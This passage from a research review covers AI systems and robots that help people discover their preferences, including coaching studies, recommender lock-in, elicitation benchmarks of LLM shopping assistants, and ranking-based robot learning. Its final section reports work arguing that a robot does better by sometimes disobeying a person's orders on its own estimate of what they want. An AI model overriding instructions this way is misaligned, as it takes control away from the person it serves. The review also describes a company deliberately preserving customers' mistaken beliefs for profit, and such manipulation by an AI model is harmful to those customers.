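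Wang and colleagues based the general shape of these probabilities on ideas about teaching, so this is another assumed learning rule. But they varied the details randomly during training so that the coach would work with many kinds of learner. This was a sensible precaution because Chan and colleagues' robots could do badly when trained on a single wrong rule.

They tested the coach on 33 people, most of whom had never flown a drone. Everyone flew two laps alone in a simulator, then up to 15 with one of three coaches, then two more alone. Participants controlled only the steering. The second coach gradually reduced its help on a fixed schedule, a method from *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which found that this taught drivers better than full help or none. The third coach made the smallest corrections needed to keep the drone safe and on course.

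| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to build independence | −27.9% | −3.5 |
| Fading help | −11.3% (not significant) | −2.0 |
| Smallest corrections | −6.2% (not significant) | −1.1 (not significant) |

The new coach's group improved the most, but with only 11 people in each group, the direct comparisons between coaches weren't statistically significant (p-values between 0.09 and 0.16). Nobody practised without a coach, so we also can't tell whether coaching was better than flying 15 laps alone.

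*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) included a group that practised alone. Its method needs no explicit model of how people learn. It compares how well novices perform with and without help in each situation, and steers the person towards situations where help makes a big difference. If help hardly matters, the situation is probably either too easy or too hard to learn much from.

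They tested it on 60 people in a driving simulator, half of them racing and half parallel parking. In racing, people's lap times improved about five times as much as with ordinary shared control, in which the computer blends its steering with the driver's. In parking, the advantage was more than sevenfold when the car started at an unfamiliar angle. People who practised racing on their own improved their lap times even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions while practising and improved less in smoothness and in driving like an expert. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that they may have concentrated on speed and neglected the rest.

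### From skills to preferences

Wang and colleagues' goal also works well for preference learning. A robot that picks every lunch could keep a customer happy while they learn nothing about the menu, so they would choose badly if it broke down. A designer could instead score the robot on how much the customer enjoys the lunches they choose without it. The drone coach had people fly one lap alone after every three coached laps, to check how much they had learned. The canteen robot could likewise let the customer choose alone on some days.

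Measuring progress is harder, because a lap can be timed but only the customer knows how much they enjoyed the curry. The same problem affects the fitted learning rules. The people steering the robot arm learned from movements that the robot could also see, and in the bandit games the researchers knew how many points each person had received. The canteen robot can't see the experiences its customer learns from. It could ask for ratings, but people rate the same thing differently from one occasion to the next. It could also use a rule fitted in a laboratory game, but that rule may not apply to choosing lunch.

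The coaches also relied on an expert. The drone coach had a program that flew well, and the racing coach had recordings of skilled drivers. Nobody can supply an expert on what a particular customer will enjoy. The designer could use the robot's best guess instead, as Tian and colleagues did when they assumed the robot knew the right tray. But if the guess is wrong, a robot that teaches well will teach the customer the wrong thing.

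Practising alone is also less reliable for learning preferences than for learning skills. A racing driver takes every corner on every lap, so they keep getting evidence about the ones they handle badly. A customer who gives up on curry after one bad plate gets no more evidence about whether they like it. A robot that encourages them to try it again may therefore help more than a driving coach does, even though a bad meal is much less dangerous than a crash.

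If the customer has no fixed preference to discover, even a test without the robot can mislead, because they may keep ordering and enjoying whatever the robot steered them towards.

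## Choosing what the person gets to try

A person can only learn about options they encounter, and a robot often decides which ones those are. Suppose a cooking robot proposes mostly pasta in its first few weeks. Its owner learns to judge pasta well but not other food. When the robot later offers a green curry alongside a lasagne, they pick the lasagne because they have little idea whether they would like the curry. The robot takes this as evidence that they dislike curry and proposes it less often, so the owner never gets the experience that might have changed their choice.

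*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls this a vicious circle. The owner's errors depend on what the robot has already served rather than occurring at random, so a small early bias can grow.

### Two dinners at a time

In Yao and colleagues' model, a dish is a list of $d$ features, such as how spicy or rich it is. The person's taste is a list of weights, one for each feature, but they don't know these weights. Each evening the robot offers two dishes. The person picks one using their current estimate of the weights, eats it and updates the estimate. The robot sees only which dish they picked.

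People in this model judge a feature well only if they have eaten enough dishes that tell them about it. In the simplest case, if $n$ of the first $t$ dinners were informative about a feature, the error in its estimated weight is at most roughly

$$\frac{t^{\gamma}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how slowly the person learns. Someone who makes the best use of their experience has a $\gamma$ close to 0, so after 100 informative dinners their error is about 0.1. With a $\gamma$ of 0.25, it could still be 0.32. At 0.5, the error might never shrink, and no robot could reliably learn from such a person. The value of $\gamma$ also limits how far curiosity or caution can move the person's choices away from their own estimates.

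The robot keeps track of every set of weights that is still possible. With two features, these fill an ellipse on a sheet of graph paper, and with more features they fill an ellipsoid. Each evening the robot does one of three things:

1. It asks an informative question, by offering two dishes that differ in a way it is very unsure about. The person's choice shows which side of a line their weights are on. The robot discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipse that fits around the rest.
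2. If the person has too little experience to answer that question reliably, it teaches them instead. It offers two dishes that both involve whatever they have experienced least, so they learn about it whichever one they choose.
3. After a set number of evenings, it serves whatever looks best.

If the person knew their own weights, each question could cut the ellipse in half. The new ellipse, drawn around the remaining half, would have 77% of the old area with two features, or 90% of the old volume with five. If the person is still learning, the robot moves the cut back to allow for the largest mistake they could be making, and so discards less. With $d$ features, the new ellipsoid would be no smaller than the old one when that mistake could exceed $1/d$ of the distance from the centre of the ellipsoid to its edge. The robot teaches the person before this point.

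Yao and colleagues prove that regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than

$$d^2\, T^{\frac{1}{2} + \gamma}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Their regret counts both of the dishes offered. Doubling the number of features makes this limit four times as large. A slow learner also delays the robot considerably. To halve the average regret per round, the robot needs 4 times as many rounds if $\gamma$ is 0, 16 times as many if it is 0.25, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.4.

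A better algorithm can't avoid this delay. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly with $T$. The limit has the same form as known limits for feedback corrupted by an adversary, which suggests that a robot gains little from knowing that the person's answers are gradually improving.

In simulations, the method had lower regret than three standard algorithms for learning from paired choices. One of the three did fairly well with users who had broad experience, but much worse with users who knew little about some features, because it could not teach them. But with the settings used in these comparisons, a robot with five features to learn about and 1,000 dinners to serve would spend about the first 200 on questions and teaching.

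### When the person can refuse

Real diners can turn down both dishes. The earlier paper *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a robot that offers one option at a time, which the person accepts or rejects. The person has a range of plausible values for each dish, which narrows as they eat it more often. They reject a dish only if its highest plausible value is below the lowest plausible value of another dish. The robot therefore learns little from an acceptance, since the person may love the dish or just be unsure about it, but it can infer from a rejection that they think the dish is clearly worse than another.

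A few bad dinners early on may lead the person to reject their best option, so the robot first builds up their experience. It offers one dish until they reject it, moves on to the next, and starts again once they have rejected them all. Later, it repeatedly offers whichever remaining dish they have accepted least often and permanently drops any they reject, until one is left.

To find the best of four dishes with 90% probability, the robot needs 80 acceptances before it starts eliminating dishes, assuming a standard version of the person's confidence ranges. For 99% probability, it needs 800. If the robot could see the rewards, going from 90% to 99% would only about double the number of rounds. Yao and colleagues prove that this gap is unavoidable when the robot sees only acceptances and rejections.

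Both models leave out people who refuse to try something because they expect to dislike it. In the 2021 model, the range for an unfamiliar dish is so wide that the person always accepts it. In the 2022 model, the person has to eat one of the two dishes, and when the robot is teaching, both are unfamiliar in the same way. But in the fruit-shopping experiment, players' lasting mistakes were mostly about fruits they had undervalued and never bought. A robot using either method could wait a long time for such a person to try the curry.

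### When people stop questioning the advice

Another problem is that the owner of a cooking robot that makes good suggestions may start accepting them without thinking. Komiyama and Noda (2021), in *Deviation-Based Learning*, show how this can stop a recommender from improving. In their main example, a navigation app has traffic data, while local drivers know which roads are dangerous. If a local driver ignores the suggested route, the app can infer that it has misjudged a road.

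In the model, the advantage of one route over another is $x\theta + z$. The app and the driver both know $x$, which describes the trip. Only the drivers know $\theta$, which stands for the roads, and only the app knows $z$, the traffic. The app has a range of possible values for $\theta$, with width $w$. Drivers overrule the app only when its error about the roads matters more than what its advice reveals about the traffic. As $w$ shrinks, this happens only on very unusual trips. Once the range is fairly narrow, the chance that a driver's choice tells the app anything new is at most

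$$e^{-C/w}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Halving $w$ squares this limit, so a limit of 1% becomes 0.01%. The app gets stuck with a small error, which costs each driver little but adds up almost in proportion to the number of trips.

Komiyama and Noda solve this by adding a third message. When the two routes look about equally good, the app says so and leaves the decision to the driver. The driver's choice then shows whether the app's estimate is too high or too low. With this message, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many trips there are. In one simulation, the loss was 99% lower than with plain recommendations.

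These drivers are experts who know their own side of the problem, and each makes a single trip. Someone still learning what they like knows less to check the advice against, so they might stop questioning it sooner, perhaps before it is any good. When they do overrule the robot, they may be wrong. However, a learner who follows bad advice eats a dinner they dislike, and the robot may be able to infer this from their later requests. It can't infer from those requests that they would have preferred a dish it never proposes. Leaving close decisions to the person still seems sensible with learners, even though they may be guessing, because they gain some experience from whichever dish they pick and the expected loss from letting them choose is small.

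### Which combinations teach the person something

Dinners and massages combine several features, and the person has to work out which ones they enjoyed. Della Lena and colleagues show that the combinations someone has experienced determine what they can discover. In their model, the person predicts how much they will enjoy a session, then divides the difference between predicted and actual enjoyment among the features. The person does this by least squares, a standard statistical method for separating effects, so the division depends on which features have occurred together.

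Suppose a massage robot offers kneading and heat. Each is really worth 10 points per unit, but the customer believes kneading is worth 9 and heat 12. They have tried each alone once and both together three times. The table shows what they would believe after one more session, ignoring random variation.

| Next session | Expected points | Actual points | Believed value of kneading | Believed value of heat |
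|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of heat | 12 | 10 | 9.55 | 11.27 |
| 1 of kneading, 1 of heat | 21 | 20 | 8.89 | 11.89 |
| 2 of kneading, 1 of heat | 30 | 30 | 9 | 12 |

A session with only heat corrects both beliefs. It disappoints the customer, who lowers their opinion of heat and gives kneading more of the credit for the earlier combined sessions. An equal mix is also slightly disappointing, but the customer can't tell which feature to blame, so they lower their opinion of both, which makes their belief about kneading less accurate. With two units of kneading and one of heat, the two mistakes cancel out exactly, so the customer could have this session every week and expect to learn nothing from it. This happens only because they overrate heat and underrate kneading.

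A company that charges as much as the customer thinks a session is worth may prefer that the customer never learn its true value. If kneading and heat cost the same to provide, the company earns more from heat at the mistaken value of 12 than from either at the true value of 10, so it has a reason to sell the two-to-one mix and later heat alone. If kneading instead costs nothing and heat costs 2.5, heat earns 9.5 at its mistaken value, while kneading would earn 10 if the customer knew its true value. The company then gains by helping the customer discover kneading. Della Lena and colleagues derive both outcomes for a company that knows the customer's true and mistaken values and cares enough about future sales.

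A company that doesn't know these values can still slow learning by repeating the combination the customer has had most often, here the equal mix. It can speed up learning by changing the mix. For example, replacing one unit of heat in a standard session with one of kneading would bring the customer's beliefs to 10 and 11, if they already know what the standard session is worth. In the long run, customers learn fastest by experiencing each feature alone, equally often.

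Preserving a customer's mistake on purpose is a form of manipulation, but a well-meaning robot could preserve it by accident if it always repeated a favourite combination. It is hard to say how often this happens to real people, because the result assumes that they divide each surprise among its possible causes as a statistician would.

### Paying people to try things

Someone who doesn't want to try an option may do so for a discount. Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, study situations like that of a shopping website offering coupons to customers who are still learning what they like. The customer picks the option with the highest total of estimated enjoyment and payment. If $\hat\mu_a$ is their current estimate for option $a$, the smallest payment that will get them to try it is

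$$\max_b \hat\mu_b - \hat\mu_a$$

which is the gap between their current favourite and that option. The canteen customer enjoys the sandwich 45% of the time and, after one bad curry, gives the next one a 1/3 chance of being good. A payment worth about 0.12 of a good lunch would be enough. After a second bad curry it would have to be 0.2.

The website can't see the customer's estimates, so it has to find the right payment by trial and error, and each purchase changes that payment. Liu and Ratliff's algorithm sometimes returns to options it has found poor, because this makes later searches easier. If customers always choose the highest total, the website's regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$. If they also sometimes explore at random, the guarantee weakens to about $T^{2/3}$. This regret measures the website's losses after payments, not how well the customer does.

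Payments can also show how much people like each option. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) vary the payments at random and watch what the person chooses. If the canteen customer turns down the curry with a bonus of 0.1 but takes it with a bonus of 0.2, they probably think it is worth between 0.1 and 0.2 less than the sandwich. From many such choices, the payer can estimate how the options compare without seeing the person's rewards. One suggested use is paying patients to take their medication. A clinic can often see whether they took it, but not how much they feel it helps.

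The method works only if the person's mistakes become rarer over time. Dogan and colleagues show that this is true of an epsilon-greedy learner who receives the payments they propose. It may not be true of someone who has given up on curry after one bad plate, unless the payments are large enough to make them try it again. The payer in both studies can also see its own reward, such as the profit on a sale, and weigh it against the payments, whereas a helpful robot's only reward is the customer's enjoyment, which it can't see.

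A system that knows something people don't can sometimes persuade them to explore without paying them. For example, a restaurant app that knows whether earlier diners liked their meals can reveal just enough to make an untested place worth a visit. According to *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026), this can fail when people have information that the system lacks, because the system can no longer be sure they have good reason to follow its advice. A household robot usually lacks some of its owner's information, such as how last week's dinners tasted.

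### Decisions for a home robot

The designer of a home robot has to decide how often it should offer something new. In theory, trials that become rarer over time can prevent lock-in, but the theory doesn't determine how many new dishes a person will put up with in a month. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, looked for a limit in records of film ratings and music listening. For four recommenders, they compared the variety of the recommended lists with how often the lists included the person's next choice. More variety soon stopped improving that rate, and it stopped earliest for people with short histories.

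If that is right, a robot should introduce new things gently to a new owner, even though new owners have the most to discover. But the evidence is weak. The people in these records made their choices without seeing the lists, so a film they would have loved but had never heard of counted as a bad recommendation. The study also placed each person's limit at the first point where more variety didn't help, which could easily come early by chance when the record is short.

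The designer could instead let the owner decide. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) treats novelty as a separate layer that can be switched on or off. With the layer on, the recommended items were more varied and unexpected, but much less relevant than those from standard recommenders. An owner might accept less relevant suggestions on a Saturday and switch the layer off on a busy weeknight.

The robot should also consider how bad a failed trial would be, and a rough calculation can help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new dish is better than the usual one by 0.25 points a serving, and the owner would eat it 200 more times. Finding out is worth about $0.1 \times 0.25 \times 200 = 5$ points. If a completely bad dinner loses 1 point, the robot can justify serving the dish more than once, which it may need to do because a single dinner rarely shows whether the dish is better. For a guest who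 is staying a week, the same discovery is worth less than 0.2 points. The calculation doesn't work for trials that could injure someone, such as a dish with a possible allergen or a firm massage on a bad back. The robot should rule those out however good the average result might be. Sometimes showing an example can replace the trial.

Finally, the designer should ask whether the trial can be undone. A robot can move a sofa back in a few minutes, but it can't easily recover one it has given away. It could store the sofa in the garage for a month before giving it away, or paint a small patch before painting the whole wall. First impressions are harder to reverse. One overcooked breakfast was enough to put the café customer off eggs, so a robot should take particular care with the first serving of anything new. It should also change one thing at a time where it can, so that an owner who dislikes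 the result knows which change to blame.

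## Asking questions, showing examples and explaining

A robot could avoid cooking some meals its owner dislikes by asking what they like, but this works only if the person has an answer. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, so they ask for a "unique tone". The chatbot asks what type, and they don't know. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that is too distant. They realise only after several drafts that they want a story that reveals a lot about them but holds back on emotion.

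Some people answer a question even when they have no settled preference about it. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes a student looking for somewhere to live. She wants low rent, no furniture and a short trip to the university, and the best place for her is an unfurnished studio five minutes away. If the search tool asks whether she prefers a room, a studio or an apartment, she may say an apartment, because apartments are more likely to be unfurnished. Her answer is a guess at how to get what she wants, but the tool treats it as a preference and recommends an apartment at the same rent but 14 minutes away.

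### Three kinds of feature

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) sorts product features by what a person needs before they can form a preference about them. The categories come from economics, where in 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities to Nelson's search and experience qualities.

People can already answer questions about a *search feature*, such as price or size. For an *experience feature*, they need to see examples first. For a *credence feature*, they need an explanation, because they don't know enough to see why it matters. Few shoppers have a view on viscose versus lyocell, for instance, until they learn how the two fabrics differ. Examples and explanations also work for search features, but asking a question can't produce a preference about the other two kinds.

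The person's *preference state* $S_t$ is the set of features they have formed a preference about by turn $t$ of the conversation. It usually starts small. For example, someone buying their first hiking boots might know only their size and the colour they want. The set grows when the robot brings up a feature in a way that suits that feature.

| What the robot does | What it adds to the preference state |
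|---|---|
| Asks how much they want to spend | Price |
| Asks how deep the lugs should be | Nothing, because they have never heard of lugs |
| Shows a low boot next to one that covers the ankle | Height |
| Explains that lugs are the ridges on the sole, and that deep ones grip better in mud | Lug depth |

The customer can now ask for deep lugs and better judge the robot's suggestions. If two boots differ only in their lugs, a customer who has never heard of lugs can only guess between them, even if the robot has found the right pair.

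Saracay and colleagues assume that one well-chosen message is enough to form a preference and that the person never revises it. They also use "experience" more loosely than Nelson did, to include looking at examples. But nobody can learn from a picture whether a boot rubs after ten kilometres. To learn about features like that, the person has to try the boots on, and perhaps walk in them for a day.

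### What people say after seeing an example

Saracay and colleagues tested these ideas on 25 people, who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant. Only seven said they were very familiar with sweaters. Each person considered the same ten features, such as neckline and material. For each feature, they could answer a question, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for either examples or an explanation. If they asked for examples, the researchers classed it as an experience feature for that person, and if they asked for an explanation, as a credence feature.

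Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% had features in all three categories. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so a designer can't sort the features once for all customers. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing the examples they asked for, and in 75% after an explanation.

These figures count any answer that wasn't blank, so they are weak evidence that people formed a useful preference. Someone who sees several necklines may just name the one that looks best on the screen. Nobody had to choose a sweater or answer the question again later. No group got a second chance to answer without help, so some people might have come up with an answer on a second try anyway. People sometimes even give reasons for a choice they didn't make.

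The figures could also be too low, because the study treated "I don't care" as a settled preference when people said it at the start, but not when they said it after seeing examples. Someone who has looked at sweaters with belts and doesn't care about belts has learned something useful. A better test would be to have people choose between two sweaters that differ only in the feature being studied, then repeat the choice a week later.

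Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, also found that people recognise things they wouldn't have asked for. Their system generates 30 versions of a text, finds the main ways in which they differ, and turns these into sliders with labels such as "formality". All 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes. One participant wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't find the words for the change, then recognised it in a slider labelled "dissonance". Tasks took 3.2 minutes on average with the sliders and 5.7 with written instructions. But people rated their success about the same either way, so it isn't clear that the extra preferences led to texts they liked better.

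### Shopping assistants with a customer who is still learning

Saracay and colleagues also built COSHOP, a benchmark that tests AI shopping assistants on customers like the boot buyer. Its 300 simulated customers shop for clothes, films or books. Each has a target item, the last thing a real person bought or rated highly. The assistant talks with the customer for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. A language model plays the customer and picks one of the five, using only the features in the customer's preference state. The assistant succeeds if the customer picks the target.

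The results date from June 2026, and developers have released newer models since. The table shows how often each assistant succeeded.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 27.6% across the three shops. It averaged 94.3% when given the customer's full preferences at the start, so it could search a catalogue. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with customers who could answer a question about any feature, and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations.

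None of the models volunteered explanations of technical features, even though their instructions included a summary of the theory. They showed examples, but often described only the features that the customer had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46%. The customers were simulated, though, and real ones might not read a description that lists dozens of features.

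GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and relied more on searching. In one in five of its questions, it asked the customer to confirm something they had already said clearly. Both habits would suit a customer who knows what they want and is short of time.

Each simulated customer in COSHOP wants whatever features the target item has. In this report's terms, the customers are discovering fixed preferences, although Saracay and colleagues write about constructing preferences. An assistant can fail to help these customers but can't change what they want, so COSHOP doesn't measure the risk that an assistant will talk people into wanting something else.

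COSHOP's method of sorting features is also rough. It relies on purchase records and treats a feature as a credence feature if it is rare in the catalogue or if the person chose it less often than its share of the catalogue would predict. This makes the author's name a credence feature for every book customer, although most readers could name an author they like. The software that interprets the assistants' questions identified the right features only 74% of the time, so some good questions probably went unrewarded.

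### Preferences that appear during the conversation

The benchmark *ACCORD* (August 2026) covers some situations that COSHOP leaves out. Its simulated users shop online or book trips. They keep some preferences to themselves until the assistant asks, and are flexible about others. Sometimes they want something that isn't available and have to settle for an alternative. They also have *triggered* preferences, which they form only when the assistant mentions a feature. For example, a runner might not know that shoes can have carbon-fibre plates until the assistant shows them a pair.

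The benchmark tested Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of tasks. In shopping tasks with a standard prompt, the models satisfied 71% to 80% of the firm preferences that users would reveal when asked, but only 9% to 23% of the triggered ones. The shopping tasks contained only about 35 triggered preferences in total, so the percentages for those are imprecise.

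The paper's travel results don't support its description of triggered preferences as the hardest kind in both settings. The models satisfied 38% to 66% of triggered preferences in travel, about the same as for preferences that turned out to be impossible. This may be because each travel search had only about 14 options, one of which satisfied every preference. An assistant could book that option for other reasons and satisfy the triggered preference by chance.

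A second prompt told the models to decide at every step whether they were unsure about the user's preferences. It didn't help overall. Llama completed only 22.5% of the travel tasks, down from 95.7%, because it kept asking questions until it ran out of turns. More questions could have revealed the triggered preferences only if they happened to mention the right feature.

The simulated users in both benchmarks follow strict rules about what they reveal. One *ACCORD* shopper wants protein powder in a 19-serving tub, but says so only if the assistant mentions that size. A real customer seems unlikely to do this. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate in customer-service tests varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026)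 compared 31 simulators with 451 people on such tasks. The simulators volunteered more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. Real learners may therefore be harder to help than either benchmark suggests.

Kim and colleagues trained a chatbot to offer several options when a person's request was vague and to refine one version when the request was specific. They tested it on real people as well as in simulation. In simulation, it generally helped users discover more of what they wanted than the untrained model did. Simply prompting a model to help with discovery was less reliable. The prompt made Llama ask more questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and in a drawing task the model uncovered less of what users wanted than it had without the prompt.

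They then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three chatbots. Of those who used the trained chatbot, 84% rated the conversation 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained one and 72% for one that had only been prompted. If the groups were the same size, the gap between the trained and untrained chatbots is one person. Some participants said the trained chatbot seemed to anticipate what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

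### Teaching a robot by ranking its movements

Few people could describe exactly how a robot arm should hand them a cup, but most could watch three handovers and rank them. The robot can learn from this in much the same way as it learns from choices. As with the dinners in Yao and colleagues' model, the person's reward for a movement $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features $\Phi(\xi)$:

$$R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

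The robot treats a ranking as a series of softmax choices, in which the person picks the best movement, then the best of those left, and so on. It uses each ranking to improve its estimate of the weights $\omega$, then decides which movements to show next.

*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to choose which movements a person ranks. *Information gain* picks the movements whose ranking should teach the robot the most. These are easy to tell apart, but they don't get better as the robot learns. Suppose the person cares only about speed and likes slow handovers. Once the robot has worked this out, it learns little from comparing slow with fast, so it shows three handovers at medium speed that differ in height. The robot's estimate of the person's preferences is very good,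 but the person sees three mediocre handovers and may think the robot has learned nothing.

The second method, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), draws movements at random from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards the ones the person ranks highly. The movements improve, but they soon become so similar that people struggle to rank them. The researchers' own method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many movements from the same distribution and shows the person only a few that differ widely from each other.

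*Improving through Interaction*, a follow-up paper by Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), extends the simulations. Information gain estimated the weights best with four features, but CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 32. CMA-ES-IG also showed simulated people better movements throughout.

Both papers report the same study of 14 people, so the second isn't a replication. The participants, aged 19 to 32, taught a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small tabletop robot to express happiness, sadness and anger. With each robot, they used a different method for each task, then rated how easy it was and how much the robot seemed to adapt to them. After each set of three tasks, they ranked the methods.

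| Method | Ease of use (0–8) | Robot seemed to adapt (0–8) | Ranking (0 = worst, 2 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |
| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |

The advantages of CMA-ES-IG were statistically significant, except that it wasn't significantly easier to use than information gain. The study measured how people felt about teaching the robot, but not whether they would still like the resulting movements a week later or whether ranking had helped them find out what they liked.

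The method also assumes that people are noisily optimal. If someone who has never taken a cup from a robot makes mistakes when ranking the first few handovers, CMA-ES-IG will still move its search towards whatever they ranked highly. In a pilot, people asked for a way to return to earlier movements, so the researchers added a box where they could save a favourite. This could help learners compare an early favourite with later movements, once they have a better idea of what they like.

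### Choosing between the three, and avoiding anchors

If the person has already used the options, asking a question is usually quickest. The robot should let them say they aren't sure, as the sweater study did, so that they don't feel they have to invent an answer. It can also let them choose between examples and an explanation, because people may differ in which one helps them understand the same feature.

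Examples suit differences that are easy to notice but hard to describe, such as the tone of an essay or the pressure of a massage. Two or three examples that clearly differ in one respect are easier to compare than a long list. For a massage, the person will learn more from a few seconds at each pressure than from a picture. Explanations suit consequences that the person can't see or feel in time, such as how a boot will grip in mud. The robot should explain the drawbacks of each option too, since mentioning only the advantages of deep lugs amounts to recommending them. Some features need both examples and explanations, and the person may not realise this until they have seen the examples.

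Any set of examples can also anchor the person, who then judges everything against what they have seen. Viappiani and colleagues describe a shopper who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life. The best matches all weigh about 3 kg, so it never occurs to the shopper to ask for a lighter one. *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (2024) found in a simulation that early bias of this kind can carry over into later recommendations.

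Adding very different examples may not solve the problem. When the student looking for housing has mentioned only the rent, the best match is a furnished room 17 minutes from the university for 400 francs. The option that differs most from it without being too expensive is an unfurnished apartment 32 minutes away for 650 francs. But she could get an unfurnished apartment closer to the university for less, so she learns little from this one about what is possible.

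Viappiani and colleagues suggest showing options that aren't the best match now but would probably become one of the best if the person mentioned one more preference. The unfurnished studio, at 600 francs, is a good example. Assume a 50% chance that the student has an unstated preference about each of three things: the type of housing, the distance and the furniture. If she has one, the chance that it would make the studio worth its higher rent is 0.5 for type, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furniture. The chance that at least one of them does so is

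$$1 - (1 - 0.25)(1 - 0.10)(1 - 0.25) \approx 0.49$$

For the distant apartment, the chance is zero. In a study with 40 people, suggestions of this kind made choices up to 78% more accurate for about the same effort. A choice counted as accurate if the person kept it after looking through all the options.

The form of the examples may also matter. Kim and colleagues cite research that found people struggle to move away from an idea once an AI has shown them a complete, polished version. A robot helping someone plan a living room could therefore start with several rough sketches, including one that doesn't fit what the person has said so far.

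## When to follow what the person says

Even after good questions, examples and explanations, a person may tell a robot to do something that doesn't suit them. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's judgement. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out what a robot could gain by sometimes disobeying, and when it would do better to obey.

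### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

As in the assistive bandit, the person gives an order in every round and the robot decides what to do. The reward of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights but makes random errors, while the robot has to infer the weights from the orders. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows the order. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward the person gets, on average, from the robot's action $a_n$ compared with the order $o_n$:

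$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}[R(a_n) - R(o_n)]$$

The customer in the earlier example orders the better of two lunches 80% of the time and loses 0.05 a day through slips. A robot that always fetches the better lunch has an obedience of 80% and an autonomy advantage of 0.05 a day, all of which comes from the days when it disobeys.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model does at least as well on average by acting on its own estimate of what the person wants as by obeying. The robot averages over all the preference weights that could explain the person's orders so far, then picks the action that looks best. It always obeys only if the person never makes a mistake. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from this robot, but the gain takes longer because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

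The simulations used ten actions and ten features, with the weights and features drawn at random from normal distributions. The person's $\beta$ was 0.5 in the softmax formula used earlier, or 2 in Milli and colleagues' version, which divides by $\beta$ instead of multiplying. Their robot used *maximum likelihood*, choosing the weights that made the orders most probable and ignoring any prior belief. It earned more than a blindly obedient robot, and its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

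A robot that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood tends to obey at the start. After a single order, the most likely explanation is that the person wanted exactly that, so the robot follows it unless no set of weights could make it the best choice. It therefore follows the first order whenever any other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would. A robot that averages over possible weights may disobey even a first order if its prior belief is strong enough. Being wrong about how often the person makes mistakes doesn't change what the maximum likelihood robot does, because a different $\beta$ rescales all the estimated weights equally.

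### A feature missing from the model

The robot's advantage depends on its model including everything the person cares about. Suppose it compares lunches only by price and assumes the person's reward either rises or falls steadily with price. Three lunches cost $4, $6 and $8. The person orders the $6 one because it is the only one without nuts. Under the robot's assumption, the person would want the cheapest or the most expensive lunch, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings a lunch with nuts. It will do the same no matter how often the person repeats the order.

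With ten lunches and one feature, this robot would never fetch eight of the lunches. With more features, it can find a possible reason for more orders. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could leave the person worse off than a blindly obedient robot would. Irrelevant extra features made a robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still eventually reached the full advantage over blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

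They also give the robot a way to detect this problem. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it would have obeyed if each had been the first order. A maximum likelihood robot should nearly always follow a first order, so a low rate suggests that its model is missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

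### Orders from someone who is still learning

Milli and colleagues' robot can outperform the person because random errors cancel out over many orders, but the errors of someone still learning what they like may not. For example, after one bad curry, the canteen customer orders a sandwich every day, even though they would enjoy curry more. The robot becomes sure that sandwiches are best and obeys every order, so its autonomy advantage is zero. The ten-order check doesn't detect the mistake, because a taste for sandwiches would explain all ten orders.

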